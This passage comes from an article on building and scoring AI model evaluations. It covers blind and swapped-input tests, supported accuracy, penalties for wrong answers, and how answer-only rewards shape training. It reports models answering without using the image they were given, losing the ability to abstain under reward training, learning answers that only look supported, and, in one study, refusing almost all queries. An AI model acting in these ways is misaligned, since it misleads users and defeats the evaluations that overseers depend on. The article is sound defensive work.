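| Words of the reply only | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Probe, run with the image | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Probe, runs with and without the image | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

A probe that guessed would score 50%. The probe in the middle row beat the word classifier on all three benchmarks, so it probably detected more than vocabulary. But it was only three points better on MMMU-Pro, and the word classifier ignores word order, which might also carry clues.

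The bottom row's result is less impressive than it looks, because the probe may only be detecting that the model declined to answer. The probe uses internal activity from the run without the image, and the researchers based its labels on the model's reply in that same run. An evaluator who has done that run could see whether the model declined by reading the reply.

Even a perfect probe would share the main weakness of a blind run, because predicting how a model behaves without the image doesn't show whether it used the image when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational. They hypothesize that some mirage-like replies come from cues in the text and others from a false picture that the model forms internally.

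### What step-by-step grading can catch

Grading each step of a model's reasoning can't show where its answer came from, but it catches false steps and conclusions that don't follow. These errors matter wherever they came from, because a reader may rely on them.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows why it helps to grade a model's answer, its reasoning, and the link between them separately. Akimitsu gave 38 models sixty graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. An LLM judge marked whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning matched a reference solution, and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. The table shows the results when the prompt asked for an explanation.

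| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The models made many more errors when given the irrelevant passage, but their answers still followed from their reasoning almost as often. A grader who checked only whether the explanation was coherent would have seen almost no difference. A judge comparing the reasoning with a reference solution might reject a valid method that the reference doesn't use.

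People can recognise poor explanations without being told that the answer is wrong. For each question, Yang and colleagues showed health professionals an explanation by GPT-4V and one by an expert, without saying which was which or whether GPT-4V was right. When GPT-4V was wrong, the health professionals preferred the expert's explanation in 47 of 55 cases and never preferred GPT-4V's. It may have helped that the two explanations would have argued for different answers.

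Finding the exact error is harder for models. *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) collected 1,027 visual puzzles with worked solutions and used a model to rewrite each solution with an error at a chosen step. In one, "parallel" edges became "perpendicular". In another, the steps pointed to option B but the solution concluded C. Human annotators picked the intended step in 92.6% of the 473 cases used for this check. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 60.9%. That model is now more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

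An evaluator can't choose a judge for this work by how well it solves the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout had similar average scores for solving them, 33.4% and 32.9%, but Llama 4 Scout found the first wrong step only 24.3% of the time.

A grader who checks each step also needs to see the model's input, or they can't check whether the X-ray shows a line at all. Even then, a solution can pass every check when the answer came from memorization, as Qwen's derivation for the truncated problem about 2^24 probably would.

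## How should an evaluation be built and scored so that unsupported answers are visible?

Someone could object that this checking is unnecessary because a correct answer is useful however the model reached it. A patient with pneumonia needs the correct diagnosis, and it may not matter to her whether the model read her X-ray or inferred the disease from her cough.

### When a right answer is enough

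The objection holds for some claims. If a company says only that its system answers general-knowledge questions well, the system may use memory and base rates, as a well-read person would. It still shouldn't have memorised the test, because its users will ask other questions. But if the company says its system reads scans, a correct answer from memory or base rates is no evidence for the claim.

The difference can matter a great deal to patients. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a cough and a fever, of whom 950 have pneumonia and 50 have lung cancer. One system has learned that these symptoms usually mean pneumonia and always gives that answer. Another bases its answers on the scan and makes some mistakes.

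| | Always answers "pneumonia" | Reads the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients diagnosed correctly | 950 of 950 | 890 of 950 |
| Cancer patients diagnosed correctly | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93.5% |

A hospital that chose by accuracy would buy the system that misses every cancer, even though finding cancer is a main reason for the scan. Reporting accuracy separately for each disease would expose the problem only if the test included enough cancer patients. A random sample of 20 people from this group has a 36% chance of including none.

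*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) grades the *warrant* of a recommendation by how widely the recommendation remains supported as circumstances change. For example, a model might recommend laptops over tablets for college students. This recommendation has "conditional" warrant if it is good advice for college students in general but not for some narrower group, such as engineering students. It has "basic" warrant if it holds for every reasonable narrower group, and "strong" warrant if it also holds for broader or related groups, such as high-school students. By this standard, the habitual answer in the example above, "pneumonia", has at most conditional warrant, because it fails for the patients whose scans show cancer.

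Vardi and Sedoc estimate warrant by repeating, rewording, narrowing and broadening a question and recording whether the model changes its recommendation. They tested seven models on 100 questions with no agreed right answer. Recommendations with higher grades tended to be on questions where people agreed with one another more, and this link was statistically significant for six of the models.

This method can't replace a swapped-input test, because it rewards a model for not changing its answer. A model that output "pneumonia" for every scan would get the top grade. An evaluator also needs cases where the answer should change. Vardi and Sedoc cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether a person would stop believing something in similar circumstances where it was false. Swapping the scan tests whether a model's answer would change in the same way.

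### The steps in order

The order matters because some steps depend on earlier ones. Graders can't see the model's input, for instance, unless someone has saved it.

1. State the claim and the permitted sources. For a chest X-ray test, the evaluator might write that the system diagnoses lung disease from the image, and may use general medical knowledge but not the patient's earlier reports. This takes perhaps an hour, and it prevents arguments later about whether a remembered answer counts.

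2. Save the exact input that the model received, after any software has shortened the text or resized the images. For an agent, also save every page and file it opened. When an upload fails, the model's reply may give no sign of it, as Asadi and colleagues warn. The log catches failed uploads, mislabelled files and leaked answers, and costs little more than storage.

3. Label whether the input determines the answer, before anyone sees a model's reply. This identifies the questions on which a model should abstain or say that its answer is only probable. It takes expert time, but the labels remain valid for every model that gets the same input and may use the same knowledge.

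4. Run the test blind. This shows how many questions a model can answer without the deciding input, and it needs only computing time. The evaluator should correct for guessing before comparing tests. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found that a small Qwen model kept 83% of its accuracy on one image benchmark without the images, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of another. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

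5. Swap the input on a subset of questions. This catches a model that has the scan and ignores it. An expert has to find or make each replacement and confirm the new answer, so this is probably the most expensive step per question. With 40 swaps, the margin of error is up to about 15 percentage points, which is enough to expose a model that nearly always keeps its old answer but not to rank two good models.

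6. Show graders the saved input, without the rest of the patient's record. This stops them from crediting the model with evidence that it never had. It costs almost nothing once the input has been saved.

7. Ask graders separately whether the answer is correct and whether the input supports it. A single mark would hide answers that are correct but unsupported. Checking support takes several times as long as a quick check of the answer. Where possible, graders should judge support before they see the answer key, to limit outcome bias.

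8. Send disagreements to a second expert, who should see neither earlier verdict. The most useful cases are those where a grader calls an answer supported although the sufficiency label says that the input was not enough. The cost depends on how many there are. The second expert should also check a random sample of the agreements, since two people can make the same mistake.

A team with little money can keep the written claim, the log, the blind run and the rule about what graders see, because none of them needs much expert time. Experts can then check whether the input supported the answer in a random sample of the correct answers. If they check 50 and find 10 unsupported, the true share is probably between 9% and 31%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the accuracy score needs a warning.

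If the claim is about reading scans, the team should also keep ten or twenty scan swaps, since no other step directly shows whether the answer depends on the scan. The team can most easily do without the second expert, though the results will then depend on one person's judgement.

### What context does for graders

There is some evidence that graders judge more consistently when they know more about the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied questions that leave out important details. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. The researchers used language models to write follow-up questions and answers that supplied such details for 1,881 questions. People and LLM judges then chose between two models' replies, either with or without seeing these details.

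Agreement among LLM judges rose by 3 to 11 percentage points with the added context, and every increase was statistically significant. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 9 points, but only one of the six increases was significant. People judged only 100 questions for each comparison, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With context, both groups also gave fewer reasons based on style and more based on content.

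The context could also change which model won. The table shows how often evaluators preferred GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining cases were ties.

| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | LLM judges: GPT-4o | LLM judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Evaluators only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Evaluators and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

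Giving the context only to the evaluators reversed the LLM judges' ranking but not the human evaluators'. People preferred GPT-4o only when the models also had the context and had therefore written different replies. People's original preference for Gemini was also weak, since the percentages correspond to 40 wins against 33, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Higher agreement among graders does not necessarily mean fairer grading, because graders can agree while holding a model to information it didn't have. For this pair of models, the LLM judges agreed most (78%) when they had details that the models had never received. Graders therefore need the model's own input, and extra context that the model didn't receive can make their grading worse.

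These details were about what a user wanted, and the graders were choosing the better reply. So the study supports the general idea that missing information makes grading arbitrary, but it did not measure how well graders detect unsupported answers.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Even with careful graders, a scoring rule can encourage models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can never gain by abstaining if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave at most partial credit.

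They propose taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × c

The evaluator wants answering to be worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t. At the threshold, answering and abstaining should be worth the same, so:

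t − (1 − t) × c = 0, which gives c = t / (1 − t)

Above t, the expected score is positive and the model should answer. Below t, it is negative and the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

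On a five-option question, a threshold of 20% sets the penalty for a wrong answer at a quarter of a point, so a random guess scores zero on average. Some American school tests used to deduct points for wrong answers too.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold and the penalty. Otherwise a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on unstated rules. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training. It explains that a fixed penalty amounts to a single fixed threshold, so it trains a model to follow whatever threshold the user sets.

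The penalty deters a model from giving answers it is unsure of, but a model can be sure of an answer that its input does not support. A model that has memorized a leaked answer may be 95% sure of it, and the last column of the table shows that it gains by answering at all three thresholds. So does a model that relies on a strong base rate without using the scan.

### An example with 200 questions

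An evaluator can make unsupported answers visible by publishing *supported accuracy* alongside accuracy. Supported accuracy is the share of all questions on which the answer is both correct and supported by the input.

Suppose that system A takes a test of 200 questions and gets 160 right, and that graders find 30 of those 160 answers unsupported. Its accuracy is 160/200, or 80%, and its supported accuracy is 130/200, or 65%. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a score s on n questions is:

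s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

This gives 74.5% to 85.5% for accuracy and 58.4% to 71.6% for supported accuracy. Accuracy is 15 points higher than supported accuracy, with an interval of about 10 to 20 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were in the test.

These intervals don't account for mistakes by the graders. If the graders had noticed only four in five of the unsupported answers, the true number would be about 37 or 38 instead of 30, and supported accuracy would be about 61%.

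Now suppose that system B takes the same test and is more willing to abstain.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 130 | 144 |
| Correct but unsupported | 30 | 6 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Supported accuracy | 65% | 72% |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | 120 | 130 |

A has higher accuracy, but B has higher supported accuracy. The penalty also puts B ahead, but it does so because A made twice as many mistakes. A still gets 30 points for its unsupported answers.

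A buyer who only wants correct answers to questions like these could reasonably prefer A if wrong answers do little harm, but one who wants a system that works from the scan should prefer B. Publishing the first four rows lets both calculate the score they need.

With 200 questions, neither lead is statistically significant if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Establishing the seven-point difference in supported accuracy would take about 340 questions, and the five-point difference in accuracy about 530. Because both systems answered the same questions, the evaluator can often detect a difference with fewer questions by comparing the systems question by question.

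Abstaining is the right response to any of the 200 questions for which the input was insufficient, so a system that abstains on those should not score lower than one that guesses. The evaluator can give a point for each justified abstention or report those questions separately.

Tu and colleagues recommend reporting every accuracy figure with the number of questions left unanswered, the accuracy on questions that both models being compared attempted, and a measure of how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Readers can then tell whether a model has improved or just answers more often. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 factual questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, a gain that can't come from attempting more questions. The Qwen model with extra reasoning training, however, only answered more often.

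### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers. If an unsupported answer earns the reward, training can strengthen whatever habit produced it.

Ye and colleagues trained several versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems that came with diagrams, then tested every version with the real diagrams. Training with the diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, from 17.5% to 41.3%. Training with a plain grey rectangle in place of each diagram raised it by 12.5 points, to 30%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain that training with diagrams did.

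Part of such a gain could come from learning the required answer format. But the 3-billion-parameter model trained on grey rectangles still got about half of the full gain on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer. A higher score after training with images is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to read them.

Longer training even damaged the small model's ability to find a named point on a graph and read its coordinate. Ye and colleagues tested this with opposite pairs of graphs, and the model had to get both right. In two runs with real diagrams, its success fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%, while its score on the geometry test rose to 43.6% and 45.3%. A developer who watched only the geometry score would have missed the loss. In a shorter run, the larger model improved slightly at the same task, so the loss is not inevitable.

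Ye and colleagues then changed the training questions but still rewarded only correct answers in the right format. One question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a graph. That point was at (−1, −1) in one version of the graph and (6, −1) in the other, so the model had to look at the graph to answer both correctly. After training on such pairs, the larger model's accuracy on more crowded graphs rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

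Two comparisons show that this gain came from the images. Models trained on grey rectangles gained almost nothing after the same 30 training steps. When each graph came with a caption that contained the answer, the gain was 12.0 points instead of 32.3, even though the model earned nearly full reward in training.

Training only on these artificial graphs lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture with one-third artificial graphs avoided that loss and kept more than 80% of the gain on the crowded graphs.

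In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in models that search for documents and were trained only on whether their final answers were correct. On questions that required combining several facts, an LLM judge found that one well-known search agent's reasoning properly used the documents it had just retrieved only 56.4% of the time. When they also rewarded reasoning that fitted the documents, that measure improved by about 14% and the answers became more accurate. However, reasoning can fit the documents without having produced the answer.

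Rewarding only correct answers can also teach a model not to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on maths problems with this kind of reward. One Qwen model replied "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable problems before training, but to only 8% afterwards. In one example, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but not where the list starts. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

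The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The Qwen model's abstention rate on the same test rose to 85%, while its accuracy on an easy set of answerable problems fell from 90% to 85%. The model also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but that figure is harder to interpret because the researchers did not report how often it abstained on answerable ones. A smaller model barely learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

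Rewarding a model for abstaining whether or not the question is answerable is much riskier. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, so when all the others fail, even a small reward probably makes a refusal stand out as the best.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model to decline unanswerable questions did not hurt its performance on other tasks, though some models in that study learned to avoid false statements by saying less.

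A developer could also use supported accuracy as the reward, but a model might then learn to write answers that look supported to the grader. It would be safer to reserve some swapped inputs for testing. The test questions also have to be new to the model. Contamination had already made random rewards look useful on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues raised a Qwen model's score on it even when they rewarded the model for matching wrong answers.
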